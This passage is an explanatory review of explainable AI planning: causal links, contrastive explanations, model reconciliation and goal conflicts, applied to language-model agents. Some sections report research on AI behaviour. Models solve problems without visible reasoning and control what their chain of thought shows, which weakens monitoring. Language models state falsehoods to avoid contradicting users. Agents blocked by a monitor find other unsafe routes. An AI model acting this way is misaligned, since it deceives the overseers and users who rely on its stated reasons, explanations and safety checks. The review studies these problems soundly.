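When a plan fails, VAL can report which precondition was unmet. A user may also want to know what a particular action in a working plan is for, and causal links show this. *Intelligent Execution through Plan Analysis* (2024) defines a causal link as a producer, a fact and a consumer. The producer is an action that makes the fact true, and the consumer is a later action that needs it as a precondition.

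A program can find the links while it simulates the plan. For each precondition of each action, it looks up the last earlier action that made the fact true. If there was none, the fact was true from the start. The program then treats the goal as one more action at the end, with the goal facts as its preconditions. Here are some of the links in the twelve-action plan:

| Producer | Fact | Consumer |
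|---|---|---|
| 2, put down b5 | the arm is empty | 3, unstack b3 from b4 |
| 2, put down b5 | b5 is clear | 4, stack b3 on b5 |
| 4, stack b3 on b5 | b3 is on b5 | the goal |
| 6, put down b4 | the arm is empty | 7, unstack b2 from b1 |
| 6, put down b4 | b4 is on the table and clear | 11, pick up b4 |
| 8, put down b2 | b2 is clear | 10, stack b1 on b2 |

The arm therefore puts b4 on the table to free itself for lifting b2 and to leave b4 where the arm can pick it up again later.

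Links also make the explanation of a failure more useful. VAL's advice for GPT-4's invalid plan is to clear b5, but the link from (stack b3 b5) to the goal shows that b3 should stay on b5 and b2 should go somewhere else.

In a plan this short, most users can see the purpose of an action without an explanation. Fox, Long and Magazzeni (2017), in *Explainable Planning*, warn against explanations that only state the obvious, such as that an action brings the goal closer. Links are more helpful when the producer and the consumer are far apart in the plan. In their example from an electricity network, a planner reverses the current through a transformer early in the afternoon so that the network can meet the evening peak, when demand is too high to change the configuration.

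The same information shows which surprises matter while a plan is running. If someone moves b3 onto b4 after action 6, two links break, because b3 is no longer on b5 and b4 will not be clear for action 11. Fox and colleagues describe an underwater robot whose software keeps a list of the fixed facts that the rest of the plan requires. At time 215 of a mission, the robot observed that two waypoints were not connected after all. The plan required it to travel between them at time 401, so the software could report that the robot needed a new plan and why.

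If an action produces no links, the plan would still be valid without it. But some unnecessary actions do produce links. If the arm lifts b4 and puts it straight back, lifting it makes the put-down possible, and the put-down frees the arm for the next action. The plan works just as well without the pair. To find such actions, a program has to remove groups of actions and validate what is left, and the number of possible groups doubles with each action added to the plan.

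*Argument Schemes and Dialogue for Explainable Planning* (2021) presents this kind of information as arguments that a user can challenge one premise at a time. One such argument is that the arm can unstack A from B because the action's preconditions hold in the current state.

### Contrastive explanation

A question about an action often implies an alternative. "Why put b4 on the table?" may mean "why not put it on b3?" A contrastive explanation compares the plan with one that includes the user's alternative. Fox and colleagues propose running the plan up to the point in question, applying the user's action instead, and planning again from the resulting state. Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, extend this to seven types of question, based on what people asked when shown plans. They turn each into a PDDL constraint.

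"Why not put b2 on b5?" has at least three readings. The user may be asking about action 8, when the arm is holding b2. A validator alone can answer this, because b3 is on b5 at that point and the action is not applicable. The user may instead want b2 to end up on b5, which is impossible because the goal requires b3 to be there. Or the user may be asking why the plan never puts b2 on b5, which takes a planner to answer.

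For this last reading, Krarup and colleagues' method adds a fact that records whether the action has happened, and makes this fact part of the goal:

```
(:action stack
  :parameters (?x ?y)
  :precondition (and (holding ?x) (clear ?y))
  :effect (and (on ?x ?y) (clear ?x) (arm-empty)
               (has-done-stack ?x ?y)              ; new
               (not (clear ?y)) (not (holding ?x))))

(:goal (and (on b1 b2) (on b3 b5) (on b4 b1)
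            (has-done-stack b2 b5)))               ; new
```

The planner then solves the changed task, and VAL checks the new plan against the original files. The table compares the shortest plans for the two versions, where each move takes two actions.

| Move | Original task | With b2 on b5 at some point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | b5 to the table | b5 to the table |
| 2 | b3 onto b5 | b3 to the table |
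| 3 | b4 to the table | b4 to the table |
| 4 | b2 to the table | b2 onto b5 |
| 5 | b1 onto b2 | b2 to the table |
| 6 | b4 onto b1 | b3 onto b5 |
| 7 | | b1 onto b2 |
| 8 | | b4 onto b1 |
| Total | 12 actions | 16 actions |

The explanation is that putting b2 on b5 takes four more actions, because b3 has to go on the table temporarily and b2 has to move again to make room for b3.

When a user asks why an action is in the plan at all, the method instead rules the action out. It adds a fact that is true at the start and must still be true at the end, and makes the action delete that fact, so no valid plan can include the action. Krarup and colleagues give an example from a warehouse in which two robots, Tom and Jerry, prepare shelves and deliver pallets. After preparing the last shelf, Tom moves to another one for no obvious reason. Without this move, the plan takes 23.5 time units instead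 of 20, because Tom is standing where Jerry needs to deliver a pallet. In another example, the user asks why Tom prepares a shelf instead of loading the pallet beside it. If Tom loads the pallet, both robots are carrying pallets and no shelf is ready. A robot can't prepare a shelf while carrying a pallet, so no plan can succeed from there.

Sometimes the alternative is just as good. If the arm puts b4 on b3 instead of on the table, the shortest plan still has twelve actions, so the explanation is that the choice was arbitrary. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) states the general aim that the user should be able to verify either that the planner could not have produced the alternative or that the alternative is no better, whether in cost or by any other agreed measure.

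The planner may also undo the user's suggestion. If the arm puts b2 on b4 at action 8, the shortest continuation lifts b2 off again, puts it on the table and then follows the original plan, making 14 actions in total. Fox and colleagues consider forbidding the planner from returning to the earlier state, but the planner could still rejoin the original plan a few steps later. They suggest showing the user how much the detour adds to the plan.

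In the sixteen-action plan above, the visit to b5 is also a detour, because the arm could have put b2 straight on the table. Krarup and colleagues note that users may be dissatisfied with a plan that includes their suggested action but makes no use of it, so they describe a version of the constraint that requires a chain of causal links from that action to a goal. This version still allows detours. Putting b2 on b5 allows the arm to lift it from there and then put it on the table, where it supports b1. That completes the chain, but the plan would still work without the two actions that put b2 on b5 and take it off.

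A comparison can show that an alternative is worse without showing why. Fox and colleagues asked why a plan used Rover0, one of two planetary rovers, to take a rock sample. When they removed that option, the new plan took 63 time units instead of 53, and the other rover did all the work. They found the reason in the problem file, not in either plan. Rover0 could not reach the soil sample and did not carry the right camera, so the rock sample was the only task it could do.

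The comparison also depends on the quality of the planner. If the planner doesn't guarantee an optimal plan, the plan that follows the user's suggestion may be worse only because the planner missed a better one that also follows it.

### Model reconciliation

A user may find the twelve-action plan too long because their understanding of the task differs from the planning model. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) argue in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* that an explanation should then correct the user's understanding. They represent that understanding as a second planning model and look for the smallest set of corrections that makes the plan optimal in that model too.

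Let M_R be the planning model, M_H the user's model and π the plan. C(π, M) is the cost of π in a model M, and is infinite if π is not valid there. C\*(M) is the cost of the cheapest plan in M. The method starts from a plan that is optimal in the planning model:

C(π, M_R) = C\*(M_R)

An explanation is a set of changes that turns M_H into an updated model M′. Each change must add something that M_R contains or remove something that M_R lacks, so it always brings the user's model closer to the planning model. The explanation is complete if

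C(π, M′) = C\*(M′)

A minimally complete explanation is the smallest set of changes that meets this condition.

Suppose the user of the five-block system doesn't know that a block must be clear before another can go on top of it, and also wrongly believes that b2 must end up on the table. As shown earlier, a domain file without the rule about clear blocks allows a ten-action plan, so the user wonders why the planner's plan has twelve. The minimally complete explanation contains only that rule. Once the user knows it, they can see that no shorter plan works. The explanation doesn't need to correct the mistake about b2, because the plan leaves b2 on the table anyway.

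A minimal explanation can stop working when the user learns something else. Chakraborti and colleagues describe a robot that has to tuck in its arm and crouch before it moves. The tuck action does both, but the user knows neither requirement and thinks that tucking affects only the arm. The minimal explanation is that moving requires a tucked arm. If the user later learns that moving also requires crouching, the plan looks wrong again, because it contains no separate crouch action. A longer explanation, that tucking includes crouching and that moving requires crouching, stays valid whatever else the user learns about the robot's model.

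The search for an explanation starts from the user's model and tries one change, then two, and so on. For each set of changes, a planner must check whether the plan is now optimal. With ten differences between the models, there are 1,024 possible sets. For one Blocksworld task, the search took 18 seconds when the models differed in three ways and almost two hours when they differed in ten.

Chakraborti and colleagues also tried a test that needs less computation. The plan must be valid in the updated model, and each of its actions must produce at least one causal link. In addition, either the plan must cost less in the updated model than in the user's original model, or the plan the user expected must no longer work. In Blocksworld, this test gave explanations of the same size as the exact method, but for two Logistics tasks it stopped after three changes when a complete explanation needed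 five.

The method assumes that the system has the user's model in PDDL and that the user can work out an optimal plan as well as the planner can. Chakraborti and colleagues acknowledge that a real system would have to learn the user's model. Krarup and colleagues' contrastive method makes the much weaker assumption that the user and the planner use the same names for actions, facts and objects.

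Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, consider it unrealistic to assume a known user model for the wheelchair-mounted robot arm they study. In their system, a language model infers from the user's question where the user's model differs from the robot's. If the user asks why the robot can't pour water into a mug, the system finds the action in the robot's model and returns its unmet precondition, for example that the robot is not holding a bottle. The user can also correct the robot's model. If the robot refuses an action because it has recorded the microwave as closed, the user can object that the microwave is open, and the system then changes that fact. Such corrections offer a way to repair the kind of missing starting fact that causes false rejections.

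### Unsolvable tasks and conflicting goals

When no plan exists, there is no valid plan to simulate or compare with others. A planner can establish this by searching every reachable state, but reporting that the search found nothing is a poor explanation. A better one identifies a small set of goals that cannot all be met.

*Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) defines two kinds of goal set. A minimal unsolvable subset is a set of goals that no plan can achieve together, though a plan can achieve the others if any one is dropped. A minimal correction set is a set of goals whose removal makes all the remaining goals achievable together, when removing only some of them would not.

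Suppose the user of the five-block system adds two goals to the original three:

```
g1: b1 on b2      g4: b2 on b5   (new)
g2: b3 on b5      g5: b5 on b4   (new)
g3: b4 on b1
```

There are two minimal unsolvable subsets. One is {g2, g4}, because b5 cannot carry both b2 and b3. The other is {g1, g3, g4, g5}, which would require four blocks to rest on each other in a circle. Giving up g4 resolves both conflicts. A user who insists on g4 must give up g2 and one of g1, g3 and g5. In general, a correction set must contain at least one goal from every conflict.

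A program can use these sets to answer questions about a particular plan. The twelve-action plan achieves g1, g2 and g3. If the user asks why b2 is not on b5 at the end, the program looks for conflicts between g4 and the goals the plan achieves. It finds {g2, g4} and answers "because then b3 could not be on b5". If the user asks how to get b2 onto b5, the program answers that this requires giving up having b3 there.

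Goals can also conflict when the number of actions is limited. With only ten actions available, the arm can achieve g1 or g3 but not both. Each move takes two actions. Either goal alone takes five moves, but both together take six, because b4 has to move twice and b1 has to move as well.

*Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations* (Eifler and Hoffmann, 2020) extends the idea from goals to other properties of a plan. In its delivery example, two trucks have limited fuel, and the user can ask for properties such as avoiding a certain road or using the same truck for two packages. The program converts each property into a goal fact. Among eleven properties, it found ten minimal conflicts. If the user asks why the red truck doesn't avoid the road between the packing station and the café, the answer is that packages 0 and 2 could then not travel in the same truck.

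The number of conflicts can grow exponentially with the number of goals. One task that Fouilhé and colleagues used, planning a family's afternoon, had 19 goals, 224 minimal conflicts and 313 minimal corrections. A system therefore has to summarise the conflicts or select those relevant to the user's question.

To explain why goals conflict, rather than only list them, Sreedharan, Srivastava and colleagues (2019), in *Why Couldn't You do that?*, look for a necessary step that cannot be reached. Their method removes details from the planning model until the task becomes solvable. It then finds the subgoals that every plan in the simplified model must achieve, restores the details, and reports the first subgoal that has become impossible. In their example, a user wants one taxi for four people. In any plan, the taxi would at some point have to hold three passengers, but a new city rule allows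 only two. The explanation includes both the impossible subgoal and the rule that the user did not know. *Exploring Inevitable Waypoints for Unsolvability Explanation in Hybrid Planning Problems* (2025) applies a similar idea to hybrid systems, which combine discrete actions with continuously changing quantities such as position or fuel.

These explanations depend on knowing that no plan exists. A planner can check every arrangement of five blocks, but it may run out of time on a larger task, so failing to solve a set of goals doesn't prove that the set is unsolvable. For hybrid systems, no algorithm can determine in every case whether a plan exists. Sarwar (2025) notes in *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* that a planner's failure on such a task leaves the question open, and therefore uses a separate method to prove that there is no plan within a certain bound.

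### Explaining a plan from a language model

Most of these methods assume that a planner produced the plan. A language model's plan may be invalid or longer than necessary, which affects some explanations more than others.

| Explanation | What it takes from the planning model | What has to compute it | What the language model's plan must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmet precondition | preconditions and the current state | validator | any plan in PDDL |
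| Purpose of an action | preconditions, effects and goal | validator, plus a program that records links | valid |
| Contrast with an alternative | the whole model and a measure of cost | planner, unless the alternative is not applicable | valid |
| Reconciliation about optimality | its differences from the user's model | optimal planner | optimal |
| Reconciliation about validity | its differences from the user's model | validator | valid |
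| Conflicting goals | actions, start and goals | planner that can prove no plan exists | no plan needed |

Suppose a language model solves the five-block task with the well-known shortcut of putting every block on the table and then building the towers. Its plan is valid but has 14 actions, two more than necessary.

If the user asks why b3 goes to the table instead of straight onto b5, the planner finds a twelve-action plan that follows the suggestion and is shorter than the original, so the user was right. The suggestion adds a constraint, which can only rule plans out, so it could not have led to a shorter plan if the original had been optimal.

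The comparison can also mislead. If the user asks why b4 never goes onto b3, the planner again returns a plan with twelve actions. This plan saves two actions by putting b3 straight onto b5, but the user could wrongly attribute the saving to putting b4 on b3. To separate the two effects, the system should also have the planner solve the task without the constraint. The resulting plan also has twelve actions, so it makes no difference whether b4 waits on b3 or on the table.

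Model reconciliation needs the most care because Chakraborti and colleagues define it only for a plan that is optimal in the planning model. The later book *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) keeps this requirement. Language models can now write valid plans for very large tasks, but a valid plan is not necessarily optimal, and *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) investigates whether their plans are. If a plan is longer than necessary and a user who already has the right model asks why it has 14 actions, there is no difference between the models to reconcile.

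A user with mistaken beliefs could come away from an explanation worse informed. Suppose the user doesn't know that b4 should end up on b1, and also wrongly believes that the arm must put every block it unstacks on the table before stacking it anywhere. In the user's model, the shortest plan has 12 actions, so they ask why this one has 14. The smallest explanation is that b4 has to be on b1. This is true, and it makes the 14-action plan optimal in the user's updated model, but only because the user still holds the false belief about the arm. When a plan really is optimal, a leftover false belief does less harm, since the user is at least right that no shorter plan exists.

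One solution is to explain only why the plan works. The system looks for the smallest set of changes to the user's model that makes the plan valid there, and a validator can test each set. For example, if the user doesn't realise that b1 is on the table, the plan fails in their model when the arm tries to pick up b1, and telling them where b1 is would be enough to correct the model. Chakraborti and colleagues show that a plan's validity is not enough to explain why it is the best one, but validity may be the only property anyone has checked in a language model's plan.

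If an optimal planner is available, the system can also tell the user how far the plan is from the best one. The explanation would then have to make this gap the same in the user's updated model as in the planning model. In the example, the real gap is two actions, so the system would also have to correct the user's belief about the arm. The user would then learn that a shorter plan exists.

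## Whether the explanations describe the agent and are being used

A planning model can show that GPT-4's five-block plan fails because b5 is not clear when the arm tries to put b2 on it, but not why GPT-4 proposed that step. GPT-4's input included the rule that a block can carry only one other, so it may have lost track of b3, misapplied the rule or imitated a plan from its training data. The PDDL files contain no information about GPT-4 and would be the same if a person had written the plan.

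### Why a plan works and why the agent chose it

A user who asks "Why did you put b4 on the table?" may want to know what the action does for the plan. The causal links described earlier show that it frees the arm to lift b2. The user may instead want to know what led the agent to choose the action.

A planning model outside the agent arguably cannot explain why the agent chose its plan, because a program computes the explanation only from the PDDL files, the plan and the user's question. Suppose a planner finds the twelve-action plan by searching, one language model finds it by working through the positions of the blocks, and another recalls it from a solved example. The program receives the same input in all three cases, so it returns the same explanation, which can't describe the differences in how the agents arrived at the plan.

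The argument does not apply where the planning model takes part in the decision. An optimal planner uses the same files as the explanation, so if an alternative takes four more actions, that is also why the planner didn't return it. Likewise, when a validator between an agent and two servers blocks a power-off call, the unmet condition is the real reason for the block, though it doesn't explain why the language model made the call.

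Defenders of these explanations can reply that users often need to know only why the plan works. Someone approving a server plan wants to know whether the load will be zero when the server is powered off, which doesn't depend on how the agent arrived at the plan. The reply seems right for a decision about a single plan, provided that the files are faithful.

It is less convincing when the user also has to predict what the agent will do next. Two agents might both move the traffic off the second server and then switch it off, one because the load has reached zero and the other only because it has learned that tasks of this kind end with a power-off. Their plans are identical, and so are the explanations. If some traffic later gets stuck, only the agent that learned the habit will try to switch off a loaded server. A user who had taken the explanation as evidence that this agent understood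 the rule would have trusted it too much.

A planning model can still give a hint about an agent's purposes. If a plan includes copying a customer database and no later action or goal requires the copy, the copy action has no causal link to the rest of the plan, and the user can ask what it is for. This works only if the domain file includes the copy action, and it shows the user a suspicious action but not the agent's reason for it.

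### Reasons the agent gives

The user could instead ask the agent for its reasons, or read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that this text gives overseers a valuable chance to notice an intent to misbehave. They add that monitoring it misses some misbehaviour, and that future changes in how developers build models could remove this chance.

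The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests new models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening. Models can now solve hard problems without visible reasoning. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used no written working to solve maths problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. The limit for the models AISI had tested before was about 6 minutes. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues write in the technical report behind these findings, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that some of the properties are weakening faster than they had expected.

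The trend will probably continue. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models reason better without writing anything down when their base model (the version before later training) predicts text better. Some kinds of later training can also make a model better at controlling what its written reasoning shows. OpenAI describes both abilities as imperfect measures of how hard a model is to monitor.

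This evidence shows that a capable model may not need its stated reasons, though not that those reasons are false. A five-block plan is far easier than a 40-minute maths problem, so a model that can solve the maths problem without writing out its reasoning could also choose the plan that way and write a plausible justification beside it. Stated plans are an uncertain guide even to behaviour, since the agents that Oota and colleagues tested often failed to complete their declared steps in order.

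A planning model can check part of an agent's explanation of its own actions. Suppose the agent writes that it put b4 on the table "because the arm must be empty before it can lift b2". The causal link from the put-down to the unstack confirms that the task has this requirement. But a PDDL file can't show that the requirement led the agent to act, because an agent could give a reason that is true of the task but had no influence on its choice. A reason that is false of the task is more informative, because it shows either that the agent misunderstands the rules or that the text doesn't reflect what it understands.

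### Fitting a symbolic model to an agent

Another approach starts from the agent and builds a small planning model of what the agent has learned about the task. Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues (2020) developed it in *Bridging the Gap* for agents whose internal model, such as a neural network or a simulator, nobody can read. The method only requires sampling from that model by putting it in a state, trying an action and seeing what follows.

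One of their examples is the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where the agent has to jump over a skull to reach a key. A user asks why it doesn't walk left. The agent's model predicts that walking left fails, but its internal representation of the screen would mean nothing to the user. The system therefore works with a list of concepts that people use for the game, such as "skull on the left" or "on a ladder". For each concept, it trains a classifier to detect whether the concept is true in a given state.

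To find the missing precondition, the system follows four steps:

1. It lists every concept that is absent in the state where the action failed. Each is a candidate.
2. It samples other states, using random walks that start from states in the agent's plan or the user's alternative.
3. Whenever the action succeeds in a sampled state, it removes every candidate that is absent there, since the action evidently does not need it.
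4. It presents a surviving candidate as the explanation. If none survives, it reports that the list of concepts is too short to explain the failure.

The failed action (stack b2 b5) shows how this works. Suppose the user's concepts are "b5 is clear", "the arm is empty", "b2 is on the table" and "b3 is on the table". All four are false when the action fails. In any state where the action succeeds, the arm is holding b2, so a single success rules out "the arm is empty" and "b2 is on the table". A success with b3 standing on b4 rules out "b3 is on the table". That leaves "b5 is clear", which is the true precondition.

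The samples can't always distinguish a rule from its consequences. The system also uses the negation of each concept, and no number of samples would rule out "b3 is not on b5", because the arm can never put b2 on b5 while b3 is there. This explanation is true but too narrow, since a user could conclude that the action would have worked with b4 on b5 instead.

Classifiers make mistakes, so the system doesn't remove a candidate after one contrary observation. It gives each candidate a starting probability, updates this after every success, and drops the candidate when the probability falls below a threshold. The main assumption is that a concept which is not a precondition turns up among the successes as often as it does among all states. With a perfect classifier, a starting probability *q*, and a concept that is present in a share *f* of all states, the probability after *n* successes that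 all contain the concept is

*q* / (*q* + (1 − *q*)*f*ⁿ)

With *q* at 50% and ten successes, a concept present in half of all states reaches 99.9%, while one present in 99% of states reaches only 52.5%, because it would probably have appeared in all ten anyway. This difference also helps with the narrow explanation above. "b3 is not on b5" is true in more states than "b5 is clear", so the same samples give it less support.

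Sreedharan and colleagues tested the method on four failing alternatives in Montezuma's Revenge and on modified versions of Sokoban. For Sokoban, they took the concepts from students who had played the game. The system found the right explanation every time. Its lowest confidence was 51%, for a concept that was present in nearly every state, but it had already ruled out all the other candidates. The method can also explain costs. When the user suggests attacking the skull, the explanation is that an attack with a skull on the left costs at least 500, while the agent's whole plan costs 20.

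The user study had 100 participants, all graduate students. In one part, students chose between the system's explanation and a shorter one. For failed actions, the shorter one just named the action and showed the state, and 19 of 20 students preferred the system's explanation, which gave the missing precondition. For costly alternatives, 16 of 20 preferred the explanation that tied the cost to a concept. Students rated the explanations they chose as only moderately complete, at 3.5 and 3.2 out of 5.

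The other part tested understanding. Students played a version of Sokoban in which they had to discover that the box could be pushed only after they turned on a switch. When they broke this rule, they saw an explanation and started again. One group read the missing precondition. The other saw a saliency map, which highlights the parts of the screen an AI agent would focus on. The highlighted parts always included the switch.

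| | Missing precondition | Saliency map |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 23 | 25 |
| Average time to finish | 44 seconds | 134 seconds |
| Average number of steps | 36 | 53 |

Both differences were statistically significant, although the researchers discarded 12 of the 60 responses because those participants did not report looking at the explanation. The result is good evidence that people learn a task's rules faster from a stated precondition than from a highlighted picture. It doesn't show that the students came to understand an agent, since they were playing the game themselves.

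When the method is applied to a language-model agent, what the fitted model describes depends on where the samples come from. If they come from the real environment, the result is a model of the environment, much like an ordinary domain file. If they come from asking the language model what each action would do, the result describes what the language model expects. That is closer to an account of the agent, but Sreedharan and colleagues also assume that the agent decides soundly given its model, and language models often don't. If asked, GPT-4 might well have answered that b2 can't go on a block that already carries b3. The fitted model would then contain the right rule but still wouldn't explain GPT-4's fourth step.

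### How translation errors reach the user

Suppose again that the domain file lacks the rule about clear blocks. An agent proposes the good twelve-action plan, and the user asks why the arm doesn't put b2 on b5 at the eighth action. The program looks for an unmet precondition, finds none, and reports that nothing prevents the move. If the user asks for a comparison, the planner finds a plan that makes this move and also takes twelve actions, so the system reports that the choice was arbitrary.

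| Question | Answer with correct files | Answer with the error |
|---|---|---|
| Why not put b2 on b5 at action 8? | b3 is on b5 | Nothing prevents it (rule about clear blocks missing) |
| Would that make the plan longer? | It is impossible at that point | No, the plan still takes twelve actions (same error) |
| Is there a shorter plan? | No | Yes, one with ten actions (same error) |
| Can b1 end up on b2? | Yes | No, whatever else you give up (fact that b1 is on the table missing) |

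Model reconciliation can do more harm, because its purpose is to change what the user believes. If the faulty file leads a planner to the ten-action shortcut, a user who knows the real rules will object that b4 can't go on b1 while b2 is still there. The method then looks for the smallest change to the user's model that makes the plan work, and so tells the user to delete the rule about clear blocks, even though that rule is correct.

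The missing fact in the last row would instead lead the system to tell the user to drop the goal of having b1 on b2, although nothing is wrong with that goal. Someone looking at the table can see that b1 is there and may object, but a user who doesn't know the scene might give up the goal.

Explanations also make some false acceptances easier to find. The answer "nothing prevents putting b2 on b5" is specific enough for anyone who has handled blocks to recognize as wrong, while a bare verdict is not. This helps only if the user asks about the faulty part of the model and knows the domain well enough to notice the error, and if the system treats the objection as possible evidence of an error in its model files.

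Many recent systems use a language model to put the computed explanation into words, which can introduce errors even when the files are right. *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces* (2026) gives an example in which a student asks a degree-planning program why Programming Fundamentals is not in semester 3. Language models tend to avoid contradicting the user, which in this case leads to a false statement. The risk is probably greatest for contrastive questions, because they usually imply that the user's alternative is possible when often it isn't.

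A fixed template, such as "The action fails because [condition] is false", would not have this problem. It is stiff, but it always states the program's result. A system could show the template sentence beneath the language model's version so that the user can compare them.

### Dialogue against templates

Whether the more natural wording is worth the risk depends on how much it helps. Fouilhé and colleagues compared the two interfaces using the conflict explanations described earlier. They recruited 131 people online, without selecting for planning expertise. Each participant had 15 minutes to do the family-afternoon task, choosing among activities such as tennis training, homework and a drink with friends. Each activity was worth 1 to 3 points, the best possible total was 27, and higher totals earned a larger bonus.

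In one group, participants picked from a fixed set of questions and got template answers that listed every relevant conflict. In the other, they typed questions freely or clicked on suggested ones. A language model, GPT-4.1-mini, translated each question into a formal query and turned the result into a conversational answer. The same program found the conflicts for both groups.

| | Templates | Language model |
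|---|---|---|
| Participants | 65 | 66 |
| Average best score, out of 27 | 20.5 | 20.8 |
| Reached the best possible score | 9 | 10 |
| Average time | 14.0 minutes | 13.9 minutes |
| Average number of questions | 22.8 | 11.4 |
| Correlation between questions asked and score | −0.16 | 0.33 |

The language model did not measurably improve the plans. The average scores differed by 0.3 points, which could easily be chance because scores within each group typically varied by more than four points. Participants still rated the conversation significantly higher for helping them improve their plans and for making the task easier. They also asked half as many questions with it, partly because the language model could turn one question, such as whether any other goal would fit, into a separate query for each goal.

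People who asked the language model more questions tended to score higher, but there was no such pattern with templates. Fouilhé and colleagues take this as a sign that conversational explanations build on one another. Alternatively, more determined participants may have asked more questions and tried harder, although that doesn't explain why the pattern was missing with templates.

Participants in the language-model group took about 62% of their questions from the suggestion buttons, which the researchers added after people in a pilot study had trouble thinking of questions. Half of the conversations ended after a single question and answer.

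The researchers checked 100 questions by hand and found that the language model had classified 91 correctly. When it misclassified a question, it usually asked for an unnecessary clarification or answered without consulting the program. The researchers did not measure whether the worded explanations were accurate, so the study can't show how often participants received a fluent answer that misstated a conflict.

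The study also doesn't show how well such explanations help people understand a plan. Participants saw which activities each plan achieved, but never its actions. The study had no group without explanations, because Eifler and colleagues had already found in 2022 that conflict explanations were more effective than none. A planner produced every plan, so the results provide little evidence about people judging a language model's proposals.

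### Explanations on robots

Robotics studies from 2026 give some of the missing accuracy figures. Besch and colleagues tested their model-reconciliation system for a robot arm on 40 recorded situations, three times each. Its explanations were always correct when the robot had not detected an object, and correct 78.8% of the time when an action had an unmet precondition. A vision-language model that received the camera image but not the robot's records was considerably less accurate in both cases.

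Most of the errors about preconditions seem to have come from names. The robot's records listed a kitchen cabinet as "ikea_bagganas", after the product, and the language model sometimes misread this as an IKEA bag. In these cases the planning model contained the right fact, and the language model introduced the error when explaining it to the user. Accuracy rose to 92.4% when the researchers added a short dictionary of such terms. The figures come from only 11 situations, and one of the two judges was the language model that had written the answers.

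In this system, the explanation describes the robot. Its software uses the preconditions to decide which actions to offer, so an unmet precondition is the actual reason an action is missing from the menu. We don't know whether the explanations help the people who use such robots, because the researchers tested the system themselves and leave a user study to future work.

*Neurosymbolic Explanation Selection in Robotics* (2026) starts from a planner's plan and attaches records of what happened at each step, such as navigation feedback or a heatmap of what the robot's vision relied on. When a user asks about the robot's past behaviour, a language model picks the relevant steps and combines their records into an answer. On 180 questions, the model selected the right steps with an F1 score of 0.91, compared with 0.62 for a method that needs less computing and compares the meanings of texts, and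 0.02 for keyword rules. In a preliminary study with 30 people, users seemed to prefer these answers to the raw records and to explanations from the planner alone.

That preference fits the limits of a planning model. If a robot drops a cup because its camera measured the distance wrongly, the plan may have been valid and every precondition true according to the software's data. In that case, the camera's records explain the failure.

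### Research, prototypes and deployed agents

Researchers are working on explainable planning. ICAPS, the main conference on automated planning, held two relevant workshops in Dublin in June 2026. ICAPS's *HAXP* (2026) lists nine accepted papers on human-aware and explainable planning, including "Can LLMs Explain Plans Well?" and "How Hard Is It to Lie in Model Reconciliation?". The workshop used to be called Explainable AI Planning, so it continues established research and is not itself a sign of revival. ICAPS's *3rd Workshop on Planning in the Era of LLMs* (LM4Plan, 2026) lists sixteen papers. Most of the titles concern building planning models, guiding planners or testing language models, but one describes a natural-language "copilot" for exploring possible plans.

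Most of the new explanation tools have a language model explain a planner's plans. One is IPEXCO, the platform behind the family-afternoon study. Eifler and Fouilhé (*IPEXCO*, 2025) describe it as the first planning system with this kind of language-model interface. Its code is public and it runs in a web browser, but they built it partly for user studies, and finding the conflicts can take so long that they compute them in advance. *Mind the Prompt* (2026) also uses language models to explain task plans. These systems avoid the gap between plan and agent because the planner chose the plan with the same planning model that is used to explain it.

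Much less work uses planning models to explain language models' plans to people. The simplest such explanation, an unmet precondition, is common in experiments, but a critic loop sends it to the language model rather than the user. Showing users the same message would take little extra effort, but there is not yet evidence that it would help them decide whether to approve an agent's plan.

Neither the workshop programmes nor the published prototypes document a deployed agent that gives its users explanations from a PDDL model. Companies may run such systems without publishing them, so their absence from research papers is weak evidence that none exist. In a related review, Dantas and colleagues found no system that gives formal safety guarantees for an agent's whole task. On this evidence, explainable planning is regaining attention among researchers, mainly because language models give it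 a better interface, but nothing shows that it is regaining use in practice.

One obstacle is the cost of the planning model. Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher describe building one as one of the main challenges in applying planning. A company that already has a model, for example to schedule its warehouse, gets the explanations for little more than the cost of an interface, but one whose agent plans in English would have to pay for a model mainly to produce explanations and update it whenever a tool changes.

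Planning models are even harder to write for open-ended environments. A web agent may meet a new form or pop-up on any page, so nobody can list every action in advance. PDDL can still be useful there as a format for subgoals. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026), language models wrote their subgoals either in English or in PDDL. The PDDL versions were shorter and closer to plans that people had written, and agents following them did nearly as well as agents following the human plans. But the language models made up the preconditions and effects, so an explanation drawn from them would only repeat the models' assumptions about the website.

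Some tasks don't fit the notation. *Large Language Model Explainability for Planning Lunar Rover Trajectories under Uncertainty* (2026) points out that contrastive explanation and model reconciliation assume discrete actions and named states. A rover that steers across uneven ground with uncertain results has neither, so the researchers could not transfer those methods to their planner.

Other formal tools can fill the same role, and many need less modelling. Dantas and colleagues report that temporal logic, a notation for rules about the order of events, dominates work on specifying how agents should behave, and that the most mature way to enforce such rules is to monitor each action as the agent runs. Checking a rule such as "never power off a server that carries load" requires only a reading of the load, not a description of what every other action does.

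The simpler tool, a monitor, gives poorer explanations. It can report which rule an action broke, but without a model of effects it can't show what would make the action safe or what an alternative would require. That may matter for the agent as well as the user. In one study in the review, a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. The reviewers warn that this finding comes from a single study, so it only tentatively supports using models that cover whole plans.

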